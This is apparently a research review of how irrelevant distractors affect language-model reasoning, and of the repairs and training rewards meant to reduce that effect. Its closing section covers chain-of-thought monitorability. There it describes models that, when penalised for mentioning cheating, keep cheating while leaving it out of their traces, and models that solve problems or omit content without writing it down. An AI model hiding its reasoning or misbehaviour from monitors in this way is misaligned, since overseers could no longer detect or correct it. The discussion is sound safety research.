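### More chances to abandon a correct answer

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy through reconsideration alone. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it switches from a right answer to a wrong one with probability a, and from a wrong answer to a right one with probability b. If its accuracy starts at p₀, then after n rounds it is

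pₙ = p* + (p₀ − p*)(1 − a − b)ⁿ, where p* = b ÷ (a + b)

Accuracy moves towards p* wherever it starts. With a = 2% and b = 8%, p* is 80%. Accuracy that starts at 100% falls to 87% after ten rounds, while accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 70%. The same tendency to reconsider therefore lowers accuracy on easy questions and raises it on hard ones.

This simplified model fits the counting tasks well. Language models are nearly always right on these tasks when they answer immediately, so further reasoning can correct very few answers but could make many wrong. The simplified model may also explain why longer reasoning seemed to be a reliable improvement when people tested it mainly on hard problems.

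Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, directly tracked each time a model's answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right as its reasoning grew longer. They gave two 32-billion-parameter models mathematics and science questions without added distractors, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the budget, they made it answer.

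Accuracy improved most at low reasoning budgets. The gains shrank as budgets grew, and accuracy fell slightly at the highest budgets. At first, answers changed more often from wrong to right. Changes from right to wrong became more common later, and this shift came sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. In one example, a model found the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, but then changed it to 198 to account for possible overcounting.

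The general pattern is plausible, but the numbers behind it are unreliable because the published counts of changes imply a net gain of 111 correct answers on 60 problems. Adding "Wait" also invites the model to doubt its current answer, so the method may create some of the reversals it measures. Zhou and colleagues report a similar decline in traces that grew long without prompting. But those traces came mostly from harder problems, which would lower accuracy anyway, and the researchers acknowledge they have not established the cause.

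Reconsideration can't fully explain the errors on the counting tasks either. Unrelated distractors about philosophy did almost no harm, so the chance of abandoning the right answer must depend on what else is in the prompt. A numerical distractor gives the model another answer to switch to. Self-priming could be part of this process if repeating the distractor makes the model switch. The two explanations would then describe the same errors but still imply different remedies. If restatements cause the switches, a model that reconsiders just as often but never repeats the distractor should make fewer errors.

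### First guesses that prolong reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model keeps reconsidering after it has found an answer when that answer differs from the rough guess it formed as soon as it processed the question.

To measure a model's initial guess, the researchers made it skip the reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question, then compared these guesses with the answer it reached after reasoning. Across three models and several kinds of problem, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half of questions where the guesses were further from the final answer. The models took about as long to reach the first answer in their reasoning in both halves, which suggests that the questions were similarly hard and that the extra length came from checking afterwards.

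Two experiments with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model support a causal link. In one, the researchers trained the model on statements that gave wrong or right answers to particular questions about how many times a letter appears in a word. Wrong statements lengthened its reasoning on those questions from 356 to 455 tokens, compared with training on wrong statements about other questions. Right statements shortened it from 601 to 412 tokens.

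In the other experiment, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached its first answer. The model wrote 31–54% less after that point. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on the letter-counting questions and rose on the harder tests. The largest rise, from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30. Many of the improvements came from cases where the model had previously repeated itself without ever giving an answer.

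None of these questions contained planted distractors, but the explanation also fits the counting tasks. The models' immediate answer on those tasks is nearly always 2. If a model calculates with the probabilities and reaches another number, that number will conflict with its first guess, and the model may go back and forth between them. Long traces would then be the ones in which the distractor had already had an effect. Gema and colleagues describe traces much like this, which consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details.

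Dang and colleagues also measured the model's attention. In the letter-counting task, attention to the question was more than four times as high when the model was about to reconsider as during the rest of the trace. In one example, about the number of r's in "strawberry", attention also shifted towards the model's paraphrase of the question and away from the steps that had produced the answer.

If the question contains a distractor, the model could return to the original, as well as to any copy in the trace, each time it reconsiders its answer. It might then restate the distractor. A long trace could therefore contain many restatements because the model repeatedly returned to the prompt, even if the copies themselves added little to the error.

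## Removing distractors from the input or the trace

A repair can remove a distractor from the prompt before the model reasons, or remove the model's restatements of it from the trace. In the earlier illustrative example, removing it from the prompt could lower the rate of distractor-driven answers from 20% to 2%, while removing it only from the trace could lower the rate to 9% at best. Removing it from the prompt also removes its direct effect on the answer, so a lower rate after that repair doesn't show that restating the distractor did any harm.

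### Instructions and rewritten prompts

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information is the simplest fix, and on GSM-IC it raised Codex's accuracy by about five points. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit on harder material. They added one irrelevant sentence to each four-option medical exam question to suggest a particular wrong answer. In one question, the right answer is "smudge cells", but the added sentence mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, which led a model to choose "teardrop cells".

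The test is deliberately hard, because a larger model wrote many candidate sentences for each question and the researchers kept the one that misled it most. Telling three small models to ignore irrelevant details changed their accuracy by half a point or less.

The method from *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* did better. It has the model rewrite the prompt and then answer from the rewrite. In the pens problem, the rewrite would be "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens are there?" On the medical questions, rewriting raised accuracy by 15.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.1 points for the medical model Llama-3-Meerkat-8B, and 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B. The benefit depended on leaving out the distractor, since accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points when the rewrite kept it. The method's weakness is that it relies on the same model that the distractor misleads to recognise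 the distractor as irrelevant.

Hong and colleagues also tested I³C, a method that has the model identify irrelevant details before it starts reasoning. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points on questions with distractors and by 0.7 to 8.0 points on the original questions. The procedure seems to do harm even when there is no distractor to mention, so the drop on questions with distractors isn't clear evidence of self-priming, although a model does have to mention a distractor to label it.

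On NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues tried a prompt format designed to help models find relevant passages in long inputs. For two Qwen3 models, the format changed the ordinary average across the 11 datasets by between −0.2 and +1.2 points, depending on the kind of distractor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average with hard negatives rose from 26.8 to 33.2, but the whole gain came from the two tests of the model's attitudes, and its average on the other nine datasets hardly changed.

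Lee and colleagues also tried three methods of context engineering, which are designed to automatically improve the instructions and notes a model receives. GEPA repeatedly revises the prompt, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a growing set of notes, and ACE organises its notes into a playbook. None clearly improved accuracy. They report that these methods often removed only some of the irrelevant material and sometimes discarded information the model needed. The methods also use language models to decide what to keep, and distractors can mislead those models too.

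### Blocking attention to one sentence

Hong and colleagues looked for a fix that doesn't depend on the model's stated judgment of what is irrelevant. They began with Niu and colleagues' method for contextual entrainment, which trains a mask to turn off the attention heads responsible for a distractor's influence. The table shows average accuracy across four models.

| Intervention | Added sentence suggests a wrong option | Added sentence suggests the right option |
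|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Turning off selected heads | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Blocking attention to the sentence | 64.4% | 65.0% |

A model that ignored the added sentence would do equally well in both columns, but turning off the heads made the models avoid whichever option the sentence suggested. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the masks only on sentences that suggested wrong options, so avoiding the suggestion always helped. The masks also lowered accuracy on the original questions by 6 to 10 points.

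Niu and colleagues' own results may include some of this overcorrection. With the heads turned off and a distracting sentence in the prompt, the correct answer had a larger lead than it had with the heads on and no distracting sentence. Their finding that certain heads carry a distractor's influence still stands, but turning those heads off doesn't necessarily make a model ignore the distractor.

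The researchers blocked every later token from attending to the sentence itself, in every layer and head. Accuracy was then close to the models' 64.8% average on the original questions, whichever option the sentence suggested.

In ordinary use, nobody tells the software which sentence is the distractor. EXCISE therefore blocks each sentence in turn and measures how much this weakens the model's preferred answer:

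aᵢ = m − mᵢ

Here m is the preferred answer's lead in logits over the runner-up, and mᵢ is its lead over the same runner-up with sentence i blocked. Suppose "teardrop cells" leads by 2, but trails by 1 when EXCISE blocks the sentence about the parrot, so that sentence's score is 2 − (−1) = 3. The sentence with the highest score becomes the candidate for blocking.

An important symptom could also get the highest score, so EXCISE checks whether the candidate sentence fits the rest of the case. It runs the model separately on the candidate and on the remaining sentences, then compares the model's internal representations. It blocks the candidate only if the candidate is much less similar to the rest of the case than the other sentences are.

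This check uses information that the model has but doesn't act on. When a distractor changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78–93% of cases. EXCISE lowered accuracy on the original questions by 1.5 to 2.1 points, compared with the 7.9 to 10.2 points it would have lost without the check.

The next table compares the repairs when the models answered without reasoning. The last four columns give accuracy with the distractor in the prompt.

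| Model | Original questions | No repair | Instruction to ignore | Rewritten prompt | EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 59.2% |

EXCISE also raised accuracy by 13.5 to 17.3 points when the models reasoned step by step, with the chosen sentence blocked the whole time they wrote. A model can't copy a sentence it can't access, so this gain comes from removing both the distractor's direct effect and any self-priming. A researcher could separate the two by leaving the sentence in the prompt accessible and blocking only its copies in the trace.

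Without EXCISE, Llama-3.1-8B called the parrot a red herring in its reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells". So a model can label a distractor irrelevant and still use it to choose an answer, though one example can't show whether mentioning the parrot contributed to the mistake.

Reasoning didn't make these distractors more harmful overall. Qwen3-8B lost 29.7 points when it answered immediately and 20.5 points with its thinking mode on. Restatement can't explain errors that a model makes without writing a trace, so these distractors have a large direct effect. However, the researchers selected them for their effect on another model's immediate answers, so the selection may have favoured distractors that work without a trace.

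EXCISE needs access to the network's internals, a fixed set of answer options, and about 25 runs of the model per question. It also depends on the distractor seeming out of place. Its check missed more distractors when they were about other people's health, possibly because a relative's medical history resembles the patient's. In the pens problem, the check might similarly miss "Last year the shop sold its pens in boxes of 6" because it resembles the rest of the problem.

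### Discarding scratch work

Trace pruning removes parts of the model's reasoning and leaves the prompt unchanged. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each step as a "try" block of scratch work and an "outcome" block with a short conclusion. To make the training data, they split a million mathematics traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", then had a larger model summarise each piece. They tested pruning on Llama-Nemotron-8B with the following loop.

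1. The model writes a try block and its outcome.
2. The software deletes the try block from the context.
3. The model continues from the prompt and the outcomes so far.

In the pens problem, the try block might mention that the owner is 57, while the outcome contains only "3 × 4 = 12". The software would then delete the restated age before the model took its next step. But the model writes the outcome while it still has access to the try block, so the age may have affected it. If the outcome is "12 + 57 = 69", pruning keeps the mistake and deletes the working that might have shown where it came from.

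Training on the two-part traces raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests to 73.6%, compared with 71.0% after training on the original traces. Pruning then lowered the average to 67.2%. The largest drop was on the 2024 AIME, from 63.3% to 46.7%, or five problems out of 30.

Sarwar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. Splitting traces at words such as "Wait" can cut a step in half, and a summary can leave out the step's real conclusion. Once the software deletes the scratch work, the model can't recover what is missing.

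They estimate that this reduces the context by about 85%, based on training data in which an average try block has 689 tokens and an average outcome has 103. The model has less text to keep available, but it writes a longer trace because it adds each outcome.

### Filtering by attention

*FROST* (2026), a method from Luo, Jiang and colleagues, aims to remove "reasoning outliers", which are sentences that receive little attention when the model produces its answer. These are often checks or repetitions of earlier steps. FROST doesn't delete them from a finished trace. It changes the way the network calculates attention, then trains the model on mathematics problems so that it writes fewer such sentences. The new attention weight for token i is

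wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

where xᵢ is the token's raw attention score. The standard formula has no added 1, so each head's weights have to sum to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful. With the added 1, all the weights can be close to zero. For example, if the context has three tokens that each score −3, the standard formula gives each a weight of 0.33, while the new one gives each 0.04.

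At any given step, the change shrinks all of a head's weights by the same factor, so it can't increase the weight on an important sentence relative to an unimportant one unless training also changes the scores. The table shows average results on four mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with FROST | Tokens before | Tokens with FROST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 44.7% | 51.7% | 1,414 | 450 |
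| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.0% | 47.6% | 1,360 | 690 |
| Magistral Small 1.1 | 20.6% | 32.8% | 1,470 | 124 |

The new formula seems to matter, because the same training with standard attention lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy to 42.3% and made its responses longer. However, the starting scores are surprisingly low. GPT-OSS-20B solved 13% of the 2024 AIME problems here but 52% in the experiments on contextual drag. It also used only about 1,000 tokens per problem, so the test may have restricted its reasoning. FROST might help less when models can reason at their usual length.

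The FROST paper acknowledges that the method may remove important steps that receive little attention. A filter that targets low-attention text could also remove harmless mentions of a distractor and keep the ones that influence the answer, since wrong answers tend to go with strong attention to the distractor.

### Pruning a graph of the trace

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, prune finished traces and train models on the shorter versions. They have a language model turn each trace into a graph, with arrows from each step to the later steps that depend on it. The model labels a step "progress" if it advances the solution, or "review" if it only checks or restates existing material. The method then removes a review step if it meets either of two conditions:

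- fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly
- it is more than 90% of the way through the graph, measured by the number of arrows from the start

The table applies the condition about dependent steps to three invented traces for the pens problem. The final answer counts as a step.

| Case | Trace | Review step | Later steps that depend on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused age | There are 3 boxes of 4 pens. The owner is 57. 3 × 4 = 12. Answer: 12. | The owner is 57. | 0 | Removed |
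| Used age | There are 3 boxes of 4 pens. The owner is 57. 3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 57 = 69. Answer: 69. | The owner is 57. | 2 | Kept |
| Correction | There are 2 boxes of 4 pens. 2 × 4 = 8. Wait, there are 3 boxes, so 12. Answer: 12. | Wait, there are 3 boxes, so 12. | 1 | Removed |

The rule correctly removes the age when the model mentions it but doesn't use it. But when the model adds the age to the number of pens, the mistaken sum and the answer both depend on the age, so the rule keeps the distractor that led to the error.

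In the correction case, the rule removes a fact that the model needed, because only the final answer depends on the correction. The remaining trace contains the wrong number of boxes. The labelling model might avoid this by labelling the correction as progress, but the step also fits the description of a review because it checks an earlier statement.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether their pruned traces kept the necessary reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model existing traces for 1,000 training questions and had it produce the answers. Accuracy was 98.95% with the full traces, 93.70% with the pruned traces, and 73.60% with traces simply cut to the same length as the pruned ones. The method is much better than arbitrary cutting, but it also removes some steps that are not redundant.

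They then trained two DeepSeek models on pruned traces and trained them further to prefer short, correct responses. On five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 59.72% to 60.95%, while its traces shrank from 8,134 to 4,660 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 46.68% to 49.91%, and its traces shrank from 7,442 to 4,762 tokens, although its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about four points. The training also rewarded correct answers, so the accuracy gains may not come from pruning.

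### Why shorter traces may keep the same mistakes

A model can often reach the same answer without a large part of its trace. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) removed steps one at a time, aiming to keep the model's answer the same. They removed 46% of the steps on average, and the answer stayed the same in 86% of cases. The choice of steps mattered: when 40% of the steps were removed on four datasets, their method preserved 84% of the answers, compared with 57% for random deletion.

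Their measure is whether the model keeps its original answer, right or wrong. If a trace ends in 69, the procedure would tend to keep whatever the model needs to reach 69, possibly including the owner's age. It could make the trace much shorter without improving the answer.

These four pruning studies measured how much text a model can do without on ordinary problems, with no distractors added to the questions. Their gains in accuracy and efficiency are therefore not evidence that pruning protects a model from irrelevant material.

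Some evidence suggests that old reasoning can be harmful. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) examines agents that work with images and tools over many steps. SPARE, a selective method that preserves visual evidence, removed 57.8% of the reasoning tokens and reached 50.3% accuracy, slightly more than any alternative, including keeping the full history. Deleting all earlier reasoning gave 42.7%, well below the accuracy with the full history. These results don't show whether the harmful parts repeated irrelevant material or were mistaken.

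The repairs described earlier for outdated traces, wrong drafts and the Idis images were tested on misleading material. But they change how the model reasons as well as what the trace contains, so they can't show how much removing only the restated distractor would help.

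## Training models to leave distractors out of their reasoning

Training can change what a model writes, so no software has to clean up the prompt or the trace. Developers can choose from several training signals, each of which would teach a model to handle the owner's age in the pens problem differently.

- **Imitation** makes example traces more likely, so the model learns to leave the age out if the examples do.
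- **An outcome reward** depends only on the answer. The model can mention the age freely as long as it reaches 12.
- **A length penalty** favours shorter traces, whatever they leave out.
- **A distractor penalty** discourages the age specifically.
- **An evidence reward** encourages the model to state the boxes and the pens, without discouraging anything else.

### Scoring the pens traces

A simple reward can combine the last four:

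R = C − 0.01L − 0.3M + 0.3E

C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. L is the number of words, numbers and symbols in the trace. M is 1 if the trace mentions the owner's age, and E is 1 if it states that there are 3 boxes of 4 pens. The weights are invented. Imitation has no term because it raises the probability of a supplied trace instead of scoring the model's own attempts.

| Trace | Answer | Length | Mention | Evidence | Total |
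|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age unmentioned | 1 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.3 | 1.16 |
| Age dismissed | 1 | −0.25 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.75 |
| Age used | 0 | −0.23 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.23 |

An outcome reward alone would give the first two traces the same score. With the length penalty, the trace that dismisses the age scores 0.11 lower than the one that never mentions it, and the mention penalty widens the gap by another 0.30. Both penalties therefore discourage a model from checking whether a detail is relevant.

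Whether training makes a trace more likely depends on the model's other attempts. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like the training of R1-Zero, makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average. With all three traces in the group, the average is 0.56, so the dismissal becomes more likely. But a model that always answers 12 would produce only the first two traces, which average 0.955, and the dismissal would become less likely. The penalties therefore matter more as a model improves and its answers stop differing.

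A penalty for using the distractor would apply to the trace that adds 57, but not to the one that dismisses it. The trace that adds 57 already scores nothing for its answer, so the penalty matters most when a model uses a distractor and still gets the answer right. It is also harder to apply than a penalty for mentioning the distractor, because software can search for "57", but a person or another model has to judge whether the trace relies on it.

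### Length penalties

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common length penalty. A right answer gets a reward of 1 − γl, where l is the response length and γ is a small number, and a wrong answer gets 0. The paper reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) experiments with a version that penalises wrong answers for length too:

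r = y − L ÷ L_max

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L_max is the maximum length. A correct answer that uses the full length scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with no reasoning. The paper warns that length rewards can also cause unexpected behaviour late in training. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that giving a length reward only to correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter responses than giving it to every answer.

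*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises individual steps that contribute little to the solution, and its method reached higher accuracy than standard GRPO with much shorter responses. But a sentence dismissing the owner's age might still count as unimportant, because it doesn't help a model that was already likely to answer 12. The same sentence could be the most useful one in the trace if the model was otherwise likely to answer 69.

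Researchers have mostly studied length penalties on ordinary problems, so the penalties' effect on distraction is still unclear. In the earlier results, the Claude models made fewer counting errors when they reasoned less, so a length penalty could help. But models also checked their work less and were less accurate after the Shakespeare passage, and a length penalty could make this worse.

### Imitating solutions without distractors

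*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) suggests that reasoning models are misled by distractors partly because of their training data. Developers usually clean this data carefully, so a model may learn to treat everything in a prompt as meaningful and then build elaborate arguments to make sense of irrelevant material. The paper proposes this explanation after examining models' traces, but does not test it by changing their training.

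Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems from GSM-DC, their benchmark of arithmetic problems with connected distractors. The example solutions contained only the necessary steps, even when the problem contained distractors. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the test problems included longer ones too. The table shows step accuracy, which requires every step to be correct and relevant.

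| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| Light | 67.3% | 64.8% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Medium | 69.4% | 65.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 82.3% | 78.0% | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Mixed | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.6% | 15.3% |

On the shorter problems, distractors lowered the accuracy of the model trained without them by 46 percentage points. Training on the hard set, which had the most distractors, cut that drop to about 4 points and did not lower accuracy on clean problems. This supports the idea that clean training data leaves models vulnerable to distractors.

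The results on longer problems are harder to interpret. Models trained on the light and medium sets did worse than those trained without distractors, but they also did worse on long problems that had no distractors, so distractibility alone doesn't explain the gap. The light set had no distractors in problems of 11 or more steps, which made its long problems much like those in the clean set. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain some of the gap.

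The results show that imitation can keep distractors out of a model's solutions. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the trained models' final answers were right. A solution can fail the step test and still reach the right answer, so the gain in correct answers could be smaller than the gain in step accuracy.

### Scoring steps during a search

Yang and colleagues then added a process reward model, a second model that scores partial solutions. To train it, they collected solutions from a model they had already fine-tuned and used software to find the first mistake in each. Defining an irrelevant quantity counted as a mistake. They labelled the steps before the first mistake as correct and the rest as wrong.

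If the same rule applied to the pens traces, "The owner is 57" would count as wrong, and so would "3 × 4 = 12" if it came afterwards. The rule is harsher than the mention penalty in the simple reward, because a trace that dismissed a distractor would lose credit for all its later work. This problem doesn't arise in GSM-DC because its solutions contain only definitions and calculations.

The researchers used the scores to guide a search. The model generated several candidate next steps, the process reward model scored them, and the software continued from the best ones. On the longer problems with distractors, the search raised step accuracy by 2.6 to 6.3 points, depending on how the model had been trained. The model trained on hard distractors improved from 18.6% to 24.2%. On the shorter problems, the gains were 0.5 to 4.3 points.

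The process reward model also learned to detect arithmetic mistakes, so some of the gains may be unrelated to distractors. The search also generates more text than a single attempt, and extra attempts can help even without scoring steps, as majority voting did on GSM-IC.

### The Rationale-Aware Reward

An outcome reward can reinforce a response that was right by luck. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, give the example of a model that correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" after identifying the wrong song earlier in its reasoning, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance". Lee and colleagues point out that wrong answers are also ambiguous, because the outcome reward is the same whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or a distractor confused it.

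Their Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) therefore also rewards a model for finding useful evidence. They built the training dataset, NoisyInstruct, from data that NVIDIA had used to train Nemotron Nano 2, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. They added hints to the questions, along with the three kinds of distractor used in NoisyBench. A hint is an encyclopaedia-style passage that helps with the question without giving the answer. For the pens problem, a hint might explain how to find a total from equal groups.

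Each question can appear alone, with a hint, with a distractor, or with both. Training then works as follows.

1. The model writes three responses to a question.
2. It marks the helpful information with a pair of reference tags, either copying it or putting it in its own words.
3. A judge model compares the marked text with the correct reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The judge also checks the final answer, which provides the outcome reward.
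5. GRPO updates the model using both rewards.

RARE doesn't penalise a model for mentioning the distractor. The model can write that the owner's age has nothing to do with the pens and still earn the full reward, as long as it marks the right evidence.

The table gives scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives. As before, they are harmonic means over 11 datasets.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
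|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

In the fine-tuning condition, the models imitated responses that contained both the reference and the answer, which made both Qwen3 models worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. In GSM-DC, by contrast, the model learned one narrow type of problem and was tested on the same type. Imitation may teach a model to handle distractors in familiar problems but damage its performance on others.

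Adding RARE to the outcome reward raises each of the three models' scores by about two points. The similar gains across models make a real benefit more likely, but the benefit is small, and adding RARE improved Qwen3-4B on only seven of the 11 datasets. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. Qwen3-4B's ordinary average follows the same pattern, rising from 34.4 before training to 40.8 with the outcome reward and 42.9 with both.

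RARE training also raised scores on clean questions, so some of the improvement is more general than resistance to distractors. The trained Qwen3-4B is only slightly ahead of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a later version of the model that scored 32.7 on the same benchmark without this training. Encouragingly, the benefit carried over to much longer prompts than those used in training. The training prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long, while most distractors in the test were over 12,000 tokens.

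Lee and colleagues report that the share of "distracted" traces fell steadily during RARE training as the outcome reward rose, and they attribute RARE's success to this fall. However, they don't define a distracted trace, so the models may have restated distractors less often, or restated them as often but stopped relying on them. Even if the models did restate distractors less often, this could be a by-product of getting better at finding evidence.

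It's also unclear how much the marked evidence helps the model while it is answering. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with RARE solves a physics problem, getting −0.7, and only then writes the reference, so the reference can't have guided the solution. The reward may still have taught the model to pay attention to the right information, but in this case the benefit would not come from repeating the evidence in the context.

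### Rewarding names from the evidence

Lin and colleagues use a simpler measure of evidence. Their questions require following a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles, and the reward counts how many of the people, places and other things along the chain a response names. The prompts are about 128,000 tokens long and are mostly distractors. Many of these are pages that looked relevant enough for an AI search agent to open while answering the question, but that it did not cite.

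The reward is

r = 0.7C + 0.3E if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where E is the share of the names that appear in the response, relative to the best response in the group. On five tests with long prompts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 averaged 53.3 before training, 53.7 after training with the outcome reward alone, and 59.0 with both. The added benefit was much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (42.9 to 43.8) and for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (62.3 to 63.7).

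Restricting the evidence reward to right answers keeps a model from earning it just by listing names. Under the simple reward for the pens problem, even the trace that answers 69 gets 0.3 for stating the boxes and pens. When Lin and colleagues also gave credit for names in wrong answers, the average fell from 59.0 to 57.1. During training, that version earned a higher total reward than the restricted one, although it gave fewer right answers and named less of the evidence.

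Training with harder distractors again worked better. The average score was 55.7 after training with random documents, 57.4 with a random sample of all the pages from the agent's searches, and 59.0 when the researchers filled the prompts first with pages the agent had opened. Most of the gap between 57.4 and 59.0 comes from one test with 100 questions, so the advantage of opened pages over the random sample of search pages is less certain than their advantage over random documents.

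Rewarding evidence also makes traces longer, whereas a length penalty shortens them. After about 120 training steps, many responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. Those responses received no reward, which pushed the model back towards shorter ones.

Rewarding models for using evidence doesn't always make them use distractors less. *LongR* (2026) rewards models for consulting a document. In a test that hides one relevant statement in a long text, the trained 8-billion-parameter models cited irrelevant passages about as often as models trained with an outcome reward alone. This is a reason not to assume that RARE works by reducing mentions of distractors.

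### Removing the words but not the influence

Direct penalties for using distractors are less common. The closest example is *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), which studies instructions that appear inside material a model is supposed to process and that the model should not follow. The study trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to the share of five requirements that a response met. Before training, all the models it examined already assigned higher probability to the correct responses than to responses that followed the distracting instructions, so training aimed to strengthen an existing preference. A reward based on what a response does lets the model mention an instruction and decline to follow it.

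A penalty on mentions carries a different risk. It might remove the distractor from the trace while the distractor still influences the answer. Suppose a model writes this trace for the pens problem: "There are 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the total comes to 69." The simple reward gives it 0.17, compared with −0.23 for the trace that openly adds 57. If every response in a group is wrong, training will favour the one that doesn't show where the extra 57 came from.

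In the earlier illustrative example, a mention penalty that stopped the restatements would lower distractor-driven answers from 20% to 9%. But the remaining errors would occur in traces that never mention the owner's age, so a reader would have no warning. If restatements only accompany errors without causing them, the rate would stay at 20% and the errors would all be harder to explain.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes earlier work on "feedback spillover", in which training on a model's output also changes its trace. Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can make it stop discussing cheating in its trace while it continues to cheat. Because that penalty applied to the output and concerned misconduct, it is only indirect evidence that a model penalised for mentioning a distractor in its trace could stop mentioning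 it but still be influenced by it.

Researchers also worry more generally about how training affects traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should consider whether their decisions will make traces less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a similar concern that this usefulness may be lost as training methods, data and scale change.

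Recent tests make it more plausible that a model could use a distractor without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

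凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The report adds that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but struggled to keep this up in traces tens of thousands of words long. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's traces reveal less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

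A model that can calculate without writing could add 57 without writing "57", and one that can omit a topic on request could probably learn to omit it for a reward. These tests show that a distractor can influence an answer without being mentioned, but none of them trained a model with a mention penalty, so they don't show how often such a penalty would cause this. Developers could measure that by varying the owner's age, as in the earlier test. If a trained model never mentions the age but its answer still changes with it, the training has only stopped the model from writing about the age.

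Rewarding a model for citing relevant evidence avoids part of this problem because it doesn't directly reward hiding a distractor. A trace in which the model dismisses the owner's age can score as well as one that omits it. But a model can still cite the right evidence and base its answer on something else. Checking for this requires the same test, because a model that correctly cites 3 boxes of 4 pens may still have used the owner's age.
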